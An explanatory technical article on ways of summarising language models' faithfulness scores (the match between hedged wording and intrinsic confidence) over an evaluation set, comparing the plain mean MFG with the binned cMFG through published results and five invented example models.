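# Summarising faithfulness and calibration scores of language models over an evaluation set

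## From a single statement to a figure for the whole evaluation set

Researchers usually want one number to summarise how a language model performs on an evaluation set of hundreds or thousands of questions. For accuracy, they divide the number of right answers by the number of questions. Scores for how a model handles uncertainty are harder to summarise. Faithfulness scores compare the wording of an answer with the model's own confidence in it, and calibration scores compare that confidence with whether the answer was right. In both cases, the summary depends partly on how confident the model is across the set, so using harder questions can change the figure even if the model words its answers exactly as before. Researchers have proposed several ways of summarising these scores, and different methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

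All the faithfulness summaries start from a score for a single statement.

### Confidence, decisiveness and the gap between them

Intrinsic confidence, C, is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how sure the model itself is of a statement. "Sure" has a practical meaning here. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, put the same question to the model again, collect 20 further answers, and take C to be one minus the fraction that contradict the original. (Other researchers read C off token probabilities or hidden states, and the choice matters a good deal, as a later section explains.)

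Decisiveness, D, measures how certain a statement's wording sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues define it as the probability that a reader would assign to the statement from its wording alone. Paying readers to rate every answer in a large experiment is impractical, so a second language model acts as judge, using a prompt with a few rated examples. In the prompt from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" is rated 0.689, and the unhedged "The answer is 100" is rated 1.0.

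The faithfulness score of the statement is then

F = 1 − |D − C|

and it reaches 1 when wording and confidence match.

The sentence about Delle was rated D = 0.689. If 8 of 20 further answers named another birthplace (an invented count), then C would be 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, the gap would be |0.689 − 0.6| = 0.089, and F would be 0.911. Had the model stated flatly that Delle was born in Épinal, D would be 1 and F would drop to 0.6. If all 20 further answers agreed on Épinal, C would be 1, so the flat sentence would score 1 and the one with "probably" only 0.689. Hedging can therefore raise the score when the further answers disagree, but it lowers the score when they all agree. Because F depends on the absolute value of the gap, a gap of 0.3 lowers the score equally whether the wording is too confident or too hesitant.

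D is a reasonably good measure for a short hedged answer but a rougher one for a paragraph of reasoning, because the judge's ratings match people's less closely on longer texts. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, rewrote 300 short answers so that each contained a hedge, and compared the judge's ratings with the values that people had given the same hedges in a survey. The correlation was 0.665 with their own judge and prompt, and 0.210 with the scoring set-up of the 2024 paper. Gani and colleagues, using a newer judge, reached 0.884 on a test of the same kind, but 0.629 on longer texts that people had rated for assertiveness.

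A rating of how assertive a text sounds can also differ from the reader's probability in the original definition. The prompt of Gani and colleagues includes an example, rated 0.129, stating that there is "little chance that anyone other than" the Peruvian novelist José María Arguedas directed the film *Mata*. A reader of that sentence would surely be almost certain that Arguedas directed it. The rating fits the phrase "little chance", which the same paper lists elsewhere at 0.13, but not the claim. Sentences built like this are presumably rare.

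### Faithful and factual calibration

The formula for F does not use Joris Delle's actual birthplace. The score needs no answer key because it compares how the model words a statement with how stable that statement is. Liu and colleagues call agreement between the two "faithful calibration".

Factual calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Under the definition used in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), a model is perfectly calibrated if exactly 60% of the answers it has 0.6 confidence in are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Both factual calibration and faithfulness as scored here differ from what researchers usually mean by the faithfulness of a chain of thought, which is whether a reasoning trace shows the computation behind the answer.

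A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. If it gives 100 answers with C = 0.6 and 60 are right, its confidence is factually calibrated. But if it states them all without hedging, D = 1 and F = 0.6 for every answer. If another 100 answers have C = 0.9 and are worded so that D = 0.9, but only 50 are right, F = 1 for every answer even though the model is badly overconfident. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) warn of the first case in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, where they note that a model can look factually calibrated and still be out of line with its internal beliefs.

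Yona and colleagues give two reasons why wording should follow the model's confidence, even though readers mostly care about the truth. Their 2024 paper uses a thought experiment in which a model learns from conspiracy forums and becomes very confident of something false. Hedging the claim heavily, because claims of that sort are usually wrong, would misreport the model's confidence. Their 2026 paper adds that faithful wording is more feasible, because it requires only information the model already has, whereas matching confidence to the truth requires the model to tell its errors from its correct answers. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help the reader of a confident falsehood, as they concede in the same paper. They call such cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to efforts to give models more knowledge.

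Published results suggest that the two properties do not always go together in practice. Gani and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. It got 62.8% of problems right on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 6.3% on HLE, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Their summary of F over each set, a variant average called cMFG*, was almost the same for both, at 0.788 and 0.760. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues report that methods designed to improve factual calibration did little for faithful calibration and could even harm it.

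Factual calibration can only be measured over a group of answers, because a single answer with confidence 0.6 is either right or wrong. Any figure for it therefore has to begin by forming groups. F is defined for each answer, so one could summarise it by averaging, though whether one should is disputed.

### Steps, traces and the evaluation set

Most responses contain more than one statement. In an example from *MetaFaith*, a response calls Obama an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". It makes two assertions and hedges only the date. Reasoning models produce far longer texts, which Gani and colleagues split at blank lines. They call each piece a step and the whole text a trace, so a short answer is a trace with one step. They assign D and C to each step as a whole, without first extracting factual claims, because they are interested in the reasoning.

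For a trace T with steps s₁ to sₙ, the score is the average over its steps:

F(T) = 1 − (1/n) × ( |D(s₁) − C(s₁)| + … + |D(sₙ) − C(sₙ)| )

With invented values for the Obama response, the statement about his profession has D = 1 and C = 1, a gap of 0, and the statement about his birth year has D = 0.5 and C = 0.9, a gap of 0.4. The average gap is 0.2, so F(T) = 0.8. If the model adds eight facts that it is certain of and states without hedging, the average gap over the ten statements falls to 0.04 and F(T) rises to 0.96, even though the birth year is still hedged just as badly. This happens because each step has equal weight, and Gani and colleagues themselves note that the steps of a long trace differ in importance.

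Another option is to count matches instead of averaging. In their work on training models with feedback about their own performance, Liu and colleagues have the model report a confidence number for each sentence, and they compute the share of sentences where that number is within a fixed threshold of the intrinsic confidence. Unlike the average, this share doesn't reflect how far a mismatch exceeds the threshold. With any threshold below 0.4, the ten-statement response would get 0.9. If the gap on the birth year grew to 0.9, the share would still be 0.9, but F(T) would fall from 0.96 to 0.91.

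Gani and colleagues estimate confidence by resampling, generating ten continuations for every step they examine. To limit the compute this takes, they examine at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and the last. F(T) is therefore an average over only those steps.

The last step combines the 1,000 or so values of F(T), one per trace, into a single figure for the evaluation set. Gani and colleagues compare two attempts at one story puzzle, in which DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps and the larger QwQ-32B took 3. A plain average over traces counts each attempt once, despite the difference in length. Questions that the model declines to answer usually drop out, because there is no statement to score. In 2024 experiments by Yona and colleagues, models declined about 1% of questions under an ordinary prompt and 10% when the prompt asked them to hedge where they were unsure, so the same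 model is scored on slightly different sets of questions under the two prompts.

### The mean of the gaps and the gap of the means

Papers in this field often report a model's average decisiveness alongside its average confidence. The difference between the two averages understates the average size of the mismatches when they run in both directions, because opposite mismatches offset each other.

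Suppose a model gives two answers. It has confidence 0.9 in the first but hedges it heavily, with decisiveness D = 0.1. It has confidence 0.1 in the second but words it decisively, with D = 0.9. Mean confidence and mean decisiveness are both 0.5, so the gap between the means is 0. But the gap for each answer is 0.8, so the mean gap is 0.8 and the mean F is 0.2.

The gap between the two means is never larger than the mean of the individual gaps, and the two are equal only if no two gaps are in opposite directions. One minus the gap between the means is therefore an upper bound on the plain average of F. The average may equal this bound or be much lower, and it cannot be calculated from the two means alone.

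In single traces from Gani and colleagues, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence sometimes equals the difference between their means and sometimes exceeds it. QwQ-32B's three-step attempt at the story puzzle has mean decisiveness 0.667 and mean confidence 1.000. Confidence is at its maximum in every step, so decisiveness never exceeds it, and the average gap equals the difference between the means, 0.333, giving F(T) = 0.667. A 75-step trace by DeepSeek-R1-8B on another puzzle has mean decisiveness 0.750 and mean confidence 0.725, a difference of 0.025. Its F(T) is 0.800, so the average gap is 0.200, eight times the difference between the means. However, resampling covered at most 20 of the 75 steps, and the decisiveness average may be based on more steps than the gap is. A trace from LegalBench, a set of legal questions, avoids this complication because an estimate from hidden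 states gave every step a confidence value. Its means are 0.565 and 0.726, a difference of 0.161, and the average gap is 0.253.

Across a whole evaluation set, too, the difference between mean decisiveness and mean confidence can be much smaller than the average gap between the two scores. On AIME, with confidence estimated from hidden states, DeepSeek-R1-8B has mean decisiveness 0.834 and mean confidence 0.763, a difference of 0.071. Its cMFG* is 0.788, which corresponds to an average gap of about 0.21, three times as large. On LegalBench, with confidence taken from token probabilities, the means are 0.666 and 0.674, a difference of only 0.008, but cMFG* is 0.793, which again corresponds to an average gap of about 0.21.

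Unlike a plain mean, cMFG* weights each stretch of the model's confidence range by its width, so some of the difference between 0.071 and 0.21 may come from the weighting and not from gaps that cancel. Still, gaps in both directions are common in these data. With the hidden-state estimate, confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65.4% of Gani and colleagues' pooled examples and fell below it in 26.9%, and the rest were ties. With the resampling estimate, the figures were 46.4% and 44.7%.

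Cancellation of this kind can make a failed remedy look like a success. When Yona and colleagues asked models to hedge wherever they were uncertain, average decisiveness fell somewhat, as it should for models that had been stating everything as fact. But the hedges were largely misplaced. Models hedged answers they were confident of and kept stating uncertain ones as fact, and decisiveness remained only weakly linked to confidence. Average decisiveness still moved closer to average confidence, so comparing the two averages alone would have shown an improvement.

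The absolute value therefore has to come before any averaging, and F(T) takes it at each step. If we averaged D and C over a trace before taking the difference, the 75-step trace above would score 0.975 instead of 0.800.

### The confidence distribution and five invented models

Once every trace has its F(T), the scores still have to be weighted. The weighting matters because of the confidence distribution, which is how a model's confidence values are spread over the evaluation set. Two models can have quite different distributions on the same questions. On HLE, with the hidden-state estimate, Gani and colleagues found a mean confidence of 0.714 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.820 for QwQ-32B. Yona and colleagues (2024) warn that a plain average of F depends heavily on this distribution, which makes it a poor basis for comparing models. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect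 Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the same reason for averaging within levels of confidence first.

An artificial example makes it possible to follow the effect of each summary exactly. The five models below are inventions, and every figure that later sections derive from them is arithmetic on the published definitions. Each model gives 1,000 answers of one step each. Confidence takes only the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the table shows how many answers fall at each value, along with the rule by which the model words them. (The names Model C and Model D have nothing to do with the quantities C and D.)

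| | C = 0.1 | C = 0.3 | C = 0.5 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.9 | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 200 | 700 | always D = 1 |
| Model B | 300 | 250 | 200 | 150 | 100 | always D = 1 |
| Model C | 300 | 250 | 200 | 150 | 100 | D = 0.5 + 0.5C |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 600 | D = C |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 600 | always D = 1 |

Models A and B both state everything as plain fact and differ only in how often they are confident. If a summary is meant to describe a habit of wording, it should presumably score them equally. If it is meant to describe the average answer a user sees, Model A should score higher, because on most questions its wording overstates its confidence by much less than Model B's does.

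Model C has the same confidence values as Model B and does hedge, but too little. Its decisiveness rises from 0.55 where confidence is 0.1 to 0.95 where confidence is 0.9, which is about half the increase it should show.

Model D matches its wording to its confidence on every answer, but its confidence is never below 0.7. The evaluation set therefore doesn't show how it would word a less confident answer, and a summary has to either leave that range out or fill in values for it. Model E has the same confidence values but never hedges.

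Decisiveness never falls below confidence in any of the five models, so no gaps cancel. When two averages of F differ for one of these models, the difference comes entirely from the weights.

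## The case for the plain mean

The simplest way to weight the scores is to count every trace once. Yona and colleagues call the result mean faithful generation, or MFG. For N traces T₁ to T_N,

MFG = (1/N) × ( F(T₁) + … + F(T_N) )

Yona and colleagues describe MFG as the expected faithfulness of one of the model's answers picked at random. Gani and colleagues use the same formula, but they expand the abbreviation as "mean faithfulness gap", which suggests that lower is better.

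There is a good case for the mean, although it has few advocates in print. None of the experimental papers introduced so far uses MFG for its main results.

### What the mean gets right

Suppose a company uses a model to answer customers' questions and draws a random sample of 1,000 from last month. MFG over that sample estimates how well, on average, the wording of the answers customers received matched the model's confidence. Each kind of question appears in the sample about as often as customers asked it, so the company doesn't have to choose weights.

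The plain mean, MFG, also requires no bins, so two teams with the same trace scores will always report the same value. The conditional average cMFG, which the next section covers, depends on how many bins the researcher uses and how they handle empty ones.

MFG is also easy to recalculate for a new mix of questions. Gani and colleagues publish this plain average for a few of their models. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, with confidence taken from token probabilities, it is 0.808 on LegalBench and 0.786 on HLE. A user who sends four questions like LegalBench's for every one like HLE's should expect an MFG of 0.8 × 0.808 + 0.2 × 0.786 = 0.804, as long as the model behaves the same way on their questions.

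Equal weights also make MFG directly comparable with the averages of D and C. The previous section left open whether cMFG*'s weighting explained part of the contrast on LegalBench, where mean decisiveness and mean confidence differ by only 0.008. The weighting explains little of it, because the average gap with equal weights is 1 − 0.808 = 0.192. Nearly all of the contrast comes from gaps in opposite directions, which cancel out in the difference between the means.

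The last advantage, which depends on the data, is a small sampling error. Suppose Model A's scores varied around their average at each confidence level with a standard deviation of 0.2. (In the invented table they don't vary within a level.) Over 1,000 answers, the standard error of MFG would be about 0.008. Giving the five confidence levels equal weight would raise it to about 0.013, because the 20 answers at C = 0.1 would carry a fifth of the total weight. But MFG also varies with chance changes in the mix of questions, which matters more when the scores vary less within each level. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the two standard errors are almost the same.

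### When it is the right quantity

MFG is the right figure for measuring how faithful one model's answers are in one known use. It also suits comparing two prompts on the same stream of questions, if the aim is to find which prompt gives customers more faithful answers on average.

Both cases need questions that represent the use, and most evaluation sets don't provide them. Yona and colleagues used two sets in their 2024 experiments. Natural Questions consists of queries from real users, although the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. PopQA's questions were built from Wikidata, and many are about obscure people and works. In their 2026 work on metacognitive feedback, Liu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult datasets, where they expected answers to need hedging. They took 1,000 questions from each of ten sets, covering subjects from film directors to school mathematics competitions.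 A plain mean over all 10,000 would describe the experience of a user who divides their questions evenly among those ten sets, which probably no one does.

### How the mix of confidences moves the figure

We can rewrite MFG by grouping the answers into bands of similar confidence. If pₖ is the share of answers in band k, and Fₖ is their average score, then

MFG = p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + … + pₘFₘ

for m bands. This is the same number as before, however one draws the bands. It shows that MFG can change for two reasons: the model words its answers differently at a given level of confidence, which changes the Fₖ, or its answers move between levels, which changes the pₖ.

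For the five invented models, each confidence value is a band. The table gives the average F in each band and the resulting MFG.

| | C = 0.1 | C = 0.3 | C = 0.5 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.9 | MFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.806 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.400 |
| Model C | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.700 |
| Model D | no answers | no answers | no answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
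| Model E | no answers | no answers | no answers | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.820 |

Models A and B word their answers identically, so they have the same score in every band, but Model A's MFG is twice Model B's. The two rows could also describe a single model on an easy set of questions and a hard one. Its MFG would be half as high on the hard set, with the same wording.

A and B never hedge, so D is always 1 for both. Then F = 1 − |1 − C| = C, and MFG is just the model's mean confidence, as Yona and colleagues point out in a footnote. Once we know that a model states everything as fact, its MFG gives no further information about its wording.

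This was the normal case in their experiments. Under an ordinary prompt, none of the five models hedged, so MFG would have ranked them by mean confidence. More accurate models generally had higher confidence, so this ranking would have been close to a ranking by accuracy. On PopQA, the highest mean confidence was about 0.8, so that model would have had an MFG of about 0.8 without hedging any of its answers. Liu and colleagues likewise report in *MetaFaith* that, without a prompt about uncertainty, mean decisiveness was close to 1 even when models were very uncertain.

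The identity still nearly holds when decisiveness is just below 1. F differs from C by at most 1 − D, so MFG differs from mean confidence by at most one minus mean decisiveness. If a model's mean decisiveness is 0.97, its MFG is within 0.03 of its mean confidence.

The mix has no effect if a model is equally faithful at every level of confidence. Model D would score 1 on any mix of answers with confidence 0.7 and 0.9. But the models tested so far are often uneven. On PopQA, Liu and colleagues found that the original models, and models trained with an earlier fine-tuning method, were least faithful when their confidence was low. For models like these, an easier set of questions raises MFG.

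Declining to answer can have the same effect, because MFG covers only the answers a model gives. Suppose Model B declined 100 of the 300 questions on which its confidence is 0.1. Its MFG would rise from 0.400 to 0.433, even if the wording of its remaining answers stayed the same.

Like faithfulness, expected calibration error, the usual score for factual calibration, depends on the confidence distribution, as a later section shows.

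### Splitting a lead into mix and wording

Model A leads Model C by 0.106 (0.806 to 0.700), although Model A scores lower in every band in the table. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Model A is ahead because 70% of its answers are in the highest band, where even flat wording scores 0.9, compared with only 10% of Model C's.

Demographers separate the two influences with a method Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. A country with many old people can have more deaths per head than a younger one even if its people are less likely to die at every age, so comparing the overall rates mixes the effects of age structure and health. Kitagawa's method splits the difference between the rates into a part due to each. Here, confidence takes the place of age and F takes the place of the death rate.

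The method is easiest to follow when only one thing changes at a time. The table below gives MFG for each combination of the two models' confidences and wording.

| | Model C's wording | Flat wording (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model C's confidences | 0.700 (Model C) | 0.400 (Model B) |
| Model A's confidences | 0.903 | 0.806 (Model A) |

We can get from Model C to Model A by changing the wording and the confidences in either order. Changing the wording first lowers MFG by 0.300, and changing the confidences then raises it by 0.406. Changing the confidences first raises MFG by 0.203, and changing the wording then lowers it by 0.097. Model A's lead is 0.106 either way, but the size of each effect depends on the order, because flat wording lowers MFG much more when confidence is low.

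Kitagawa's method takes the average of the two routes. In terms of the shares p and band averages F of the two models, it adds up over the bands:

mix = sum of (p_A − p_C) × (F_A + F_C)/2

wording = sum of (F_A − F_C) × (p_A + p_C)/2

Averaged over the two routes, the mix of confidences contributes +0.305 to Model A's lead and the wording contributes −0.199. Averaging is a convention, and someone with a reason to prefer one route could report that route's figures instead. The signs are the same on both routes. Model A's wording reduces its lead, but its mix of confidences outweighs this.

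Unlike the plain mean, the split needs bands, and both models must have answers in every band. Model D gives no answers below C = 0.7, so splitting its lead over Model C would require guessing how Model D would word less confident answers.

Published averages are rarely enough to split a change in MFG exactly between confidence and wording, but they sometimes show which part must be large. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with a version further trained on long reasoning traces. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, mean confidence estimated from hidden states hardly changed, from 0.911 to 0.925, but mean decisiveness dropped from 0.959 to 0.584. By the bound above, the original model's MFG is at least 0.911 − 0.041 = 0.870. The retrained model's MFG is at most one minus the difference between its two means, or 0.659, so MFG fell by at least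 0.21. If the original model's answers had all been equally decisive, changing only the confidences would have raised MFG by 0.014, so the fall would come from the later change in wording.

Other changes in training are harder to interpret. The same researchers compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-8B, which shares its base model but learned from a larger model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-8B had lower confidence, based on token probabilities, and higher decisiveness. Both the mix of confidence levels and the wording differed, and separating their effects would require each model's band shares and band averages.

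### The mix as part of what users experience

A defender of the mean can accept this arithmetic and still object to adjusting for how often each model is unsure. Model A's users do read answers whose wording better matches the model's confidence, with an average gap of 0.194 compared with 0.300 for Model C. Model C is better at hedging, but most of its answers need a lot of hedging and it gives them too little. Users have no particular reason to care whether a small gap comes from careful wording or from a model that is seldom unsure.

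The argument for the plain mean seems right when both models have answered the same questions and those questions represent the intended use, because differences in confidence then come from the models as much as differences in wording do. The argument is much weaker when the models have answered different questions, since part of one model's lead may come from the questions. The plain mean also doesn't help someone who wants to know how a model will word its answers in a new setting, where the mix of confidences will be different.

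Even on the same questions, a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. If further training made Model B repeat its first answer every time, C would rise to 1 on every question, and its MFG would also rise to 1. But the model would be no better at expressing doubt, and it might be wrong just as often.

Optimising for the mean can also direct effort to the wrong place. Model A has 100 answers with confidence of 0.5 or less, and it states all of them as fact. Correcting the wording of all 100 would raise its MFG by 0.064. Softening the 700 answers at C = 0.9 from D = 1 to D = 0.9 would raise it by 0.070. A developer could therefore raise MFG more by slightly hedging answers the model is nearly sure of than by fixing the ones where a reader most needs a warning. Gani and colleagues advise reporting MFG alongside a summary that does not depend on how often each level of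 confidence occurs.

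## Giving every confidence level equal weight

In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a second summary for comparing models whose confidence distributions differ. Conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, is the average score a model would get if every level of confidence were equally common:

cMFG = E[ F | C = v ], averaged over v, with v uniform between 0 and 1

Here E[ F | C = v ] is the expected score of an answer in which the model has confidence v. An evaluation set seldom has enough answers at one exact value of v. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, take the mean of F in each bin, and average the ten means:

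cMFG ≈ ( F₁ + F₂ + … + F₁₀ ) / 10

Five bins, each 0.2 wide, are enough for the five invented models because their confidence takes only five values. Models A and B have the same bin scores, so both get (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5 = 0.50. Model C gets (0.55 + 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.95)/5 = 0.75. Model C now ranks above Model A, the reverse of their order under the plain mean, and Models A and B, which never hedge, now tie.

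Equal weights also change which improvements raise the score most. Softening Model A's 700 answers at C = 0.9 raised its MFG slightly more than correcting all 100 answers with confidence of 0.5 or less. The first change raised cMFG by 0.02 and the second by 0.42. However, equal weights mean that a few answers can decide the score. Each of Model A's 20 answers at C = 0.1 counts as much as 35 of its answers at C = 0.9.

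### Standardising to a common mix

cMFG is a case of direct standardisation, which epidemiologists have long used to compare death rates between two countries. They take each country's death rate at every age and work out what its overall rate would be if both countries had the same age structure. They call that shared age structure the reference population. For cMFG, the reference population is an imaginary evaluation set with equally many answers at every level of confidence.

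MFG weights each bin's score by the share of the model's answers that fall in that bin. A standardised score uses the same weights for both models, and cMFG weights every bin equally. Model C scores higher than Model A in every bin, so its overall score is higher under any shared set of weights. The reversal in the previous section was possible only because the two models had different weights.

Standardisation removes only the effect of differences in confidence. Suppose a model's answers at C = 0.9 are mostly dates on one evaluation set and mostly legal opinions on another. If the model hedges opinions more readily than dates, its cMFG will differ between the two sets, even though both scores give every confidence level equal weight.

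### Why the reference should be uniform

Epidemiologists usually choose a reference that resembles a real population. The World Health Organization's standard, for instance, follows the average age structure expected for the world between 2000 and 2025. A uniform reference population would have as many 95-year-olds as 25-year-olds, and few epidemiologists would want death rates for it. Yona and colleagues describe cMFG as simulating MFG with uniformly random confidence scores, but they don't argue that any real stream of questions would produce uniformly distributed scores.

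The choice of reference matters whenever neither model is better in every bin. For example, Model C's wording follows D = 0.5 + 0.5C, while its mirror image, D = 0.5C, hedges too much. From the lowest-confidence bin to the highest, the mirror image scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. The table gives the standardised score of each under three references.

| Reference mix | D = 0.5 + 0.5C | D = 0.5C |
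|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Model A's (mostly confident) | 0.903 | 0.597 |
| Model B's (mostly unsure) | 0.700 | 0.800 |

The wordings tie under the uniform reference, but each of the other references produces a clear winner. Someone who expects mostly easy questions should prefer the first wording by a wide margin, and cMFG would not show this.

There is no single mix of confidence levels to expect in practice, because two models answering the same questions will have different confidences. Kitagawa's method averages the two models' mixes to work out how much of a difference is due to wording. With that average as the reference, Model A's wording puts it 0.199 behind Model C, compared with 0.25 under equal weights. But the average changes with every pair of models, so scores from different papers could not be compared.

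The best argument for giving every confidence level equal weight seems to be that the choice, though arbitrary, is the same for everyone, and researchers can apply it without knowing how people will use the model. Equal weighting also ensures that uncertain answers count, even for a model that is seldom unsure. There is little reason to prefer it for a decision about a single use where the mix of confidence levels is roughly known.

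### The 2024 experiment

Yona and colleagues tested five models that have since been superseded: Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra from Google, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo from OpenAI. Each model answered questions from PopQA and Natural Questions under four prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for a full answer in at most one sentence. The second also told the model to be less specific where it was unsure, and the third told it to hedge in those cases. The fourth added four worked examples to the hedging prompt, two with confident answers stated flatly and two with uncertain answers that were hedged.

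The researchers scored the answer each model produced by always choosing the most probable next token. The table gives the lowest and highest cMFG among the five models.

| Prompt | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Less specific where unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge where unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge, with examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

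Of the 40 results, 36 are 0.57 or lower, close to the 0.5 that a model can get without tracking its confidence. On PopQA with the ordinary prompt, the model that would have had a plain mean of about 0.8 had a cMFG of at most 0.54.

The best result was Gemini Ultra's 0.70 on PopQA when asked to hedge, but it varied with the dataset and prompt. With the same prompt, the model scored 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding the worked examples lowered its PopQA score to 0.53, but raised GPT-4-turbo's from 0.58 to 0.63. Yona and colleagues concluded that prompting could not easily steer these models towards faithful wording, and the spread of results supports that conclusion.

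### How later papers used it

Liu and colleagues' *MetaFaith* compares 16 models on ten datasets, so it uses cMFG to control for differences in the confidence distribution. The datasets cover topics from obscure facts to school science and mathematics, with 1,000 questions from each. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average cMFG scores over the ten datasets ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of the tested prompts for each model and dataset, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

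Liu and colleagues' own method adds a system prompt, written by another language model, that describes the model as keenly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On PopQA, it raised the cMFG of four models from 0.51–0.60 to 0.63–0.75. When Liu and colleagues removed the description and kept the hedging language, the models still reached 0.60–0.69, retaining between about half and three quarters of each model's gain.

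Later in 2025, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues used cMFG to evaluate a fine-tuning method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They sampled answers from a model, measured how consistent each was with the others, inserted a matching hedge such as "quite likely", and trained the model on the result. Training raised the PopQA scores of three small open models from 0.52 or 0.53 to 0.71 to 0.79 when the hedge was part of the answer sentence, but only to 0.59 to 0.73 when it was appended as a separate sentence.

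Eikema and colleagues chose cMFG because its definition of confidence was closest to their own. They did not give the confidence distribution as a reason, and it was also less of a concern in their experiment. Training barely changed how often the model they examined gave each answer, so its confidences should have stayed about the same, and the plain mean would presumably have shown the improvement too.

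Giving each confidence level equal weight still affects what the scores describe. After training, OLMo2 13B called its answer "impossible" on 34% of 932 PopQA questions and "certain" on only 1.8%, or about 17. If its hedges are a rough guide to its confidence, the top bin had few answers but a tenth of the weight. The largest losses from training were among high-confidence answers, so a plain mean would have almost hidden them.

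Two papers from 2026 still use cMFG. In their paper on metacognition, Yona and colleagues call raw faithfulness scores "confounded" by the confidence distribution, and put current models' cMFG at 0.5 to 0.7. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* covers 13 models and 11 datasets. It measures a model's average confidence when it uses a given phrase, such as "I think", and correlates those averages with the model's cMFG across datasets. The correlation ranged from −0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.68 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

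For models that rarely hedge, the same correlation with the plain mean would almost automatically be positive, because both quantities would rise and fall with mean confidence. The mixed signs are consistent with cMFG having removed that link, but empty bins could also produce negative correlations, as explained below.

### What "equally sized" means

Yona and colleagues (2024) describe using "10 equally-sized bins", and *MetaFaith* uses the same phrase. This could mean equal-width bins, which each cover the same length of the confidence scale (for example, 0.3 to 0.4), or equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. With equal-mass bins, a confident model would have several narrow bins near 1 and one wide bin lower down.

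Under the second reading, cMFG is just the plain mean. Suppose N answers go into m bins of N/m answers each. The mean in a bin is the sum of its scores divided by N/m, so the average over bins is

(1/m) × [ (m/N) × (sum of F in bin 1) + … + (m/N) × (sum of F in bin m) ]

The m and the 1/m cancel, which leaves

(1/N) × (sum of F over all answers) = MFG

The result holds exactly, even if one assigns answers to the bins at random. Model A's 1,000 answers, split into ten bins of 100, would again score 0.806, and Model C's would score 0.700. A programmer who took "equally-sized" to mean that each bin holds the same number of answers would therefore undo the correction without seeing an error message.

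The authors clearly intended equal widths. A uniform v gives each stretch of the scale weight in proportion to its length, which equal-mass bins with equal weights do not. Eikema and colleagues list the intervals they used, from 0 to 0.1 and so on up to 0.9 to 1, and the 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues uses the words "equal-width". (The variant cMFG* does use equal-mass bins, but it weights them by width.)

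Even with bins of equal width, the score depends slightly on which bin takes the values that fall on an edge. With 20 further answers, C can only be a multiple of 0.05, and many of those values fall exactly on an edge. Eikema and colleagues put each edge value in the lower bin, so their first bin covers 0, 0.05 and 0.1, and the second covers 0.15 and 0.2. If the possible values within each bin are equally common, a model that states everything as fact gets a cMFG of 0.52. With edge values in the upper bin, the same model gets 0.48. The untrained models' scores of 0.52 and 0.53 are therefore about what a model would get by stating everything as fact, and scoring 0.02 above 0.5 should not count as a sign of faithfulness.

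### Bins with no answers

The definition asks for the expected score at every confidence from 0 to 1, but a model may give no answers at all in part of that range. Model D words every answer perfectly and is never less than 70% confident, so three of its five bins are empty. Whoever computes its cMFG has to decide what to do with them. The table compares three rules. (Models A and B get 0.50 under all of them, because they have no empty bins.)

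| | Leave empty bins out | Count them as 0.5 | Count them as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C (hedges too little) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model D (perfectly faithful) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Model E (never hedges) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Leaving out empty bins gives Model D a fair score, but it brings back the problem that cMFG was supposed to solve. Model E states everything as fact, as Models A and B do, yet it scores 0.80 while they score 0.50, because its confidence is never low. It also scores higher overall than Model C, although Model C scores higher in both bins where Model E has answers.

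Counting an empty bin as 0.5 assumes that the model would do no better there than one whose wording ignores its confidence. This puts the perfectly faithful Model D below Model C. The penalty also depends on the number of bins. If we used ten bins, only two would contain any of Model D's answers, and its score would drop from 0.70 to 0.60. Counting empty bins as 0 is harsher and puts Model D below models that never hedge.

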